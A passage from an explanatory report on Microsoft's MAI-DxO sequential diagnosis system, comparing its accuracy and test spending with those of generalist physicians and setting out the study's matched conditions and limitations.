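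Reference materials therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. The result also depends on the type of case. Lapid (2026) reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%, making it 1.7 times as accurate.

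*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes other conditions that the researchers matched between physicians and AI systems. Both started from the same short summary and questioned the same language model, which had the case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. The 21 physicians had no limit on time or tests, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case.

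The difference in spending on tests does not explain the difference in accuracy. The physicians ordered tests and visits worth $2,963 per case and were right 20% of the time. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO spent $7,184 per case and was right 85.5% of the time, but a version that spent only $2,396 was still right 79.9% of the time.

The physicians were all generalists working alone, who would normally refer many such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with knowledge across all of medicine should instead be compared with a hospital team. The designers could also refine MAI-DxO on 248 cases in the same format before the final test on 56 new ones, while the physicians had no such practice. None of the journal's patients were healthy, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO or the physicians would diagnose a disease that was not there.

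Written cases also leave out some of what a doctor learns in person. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of physicians with AI rely on simulated or structured cases. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients.
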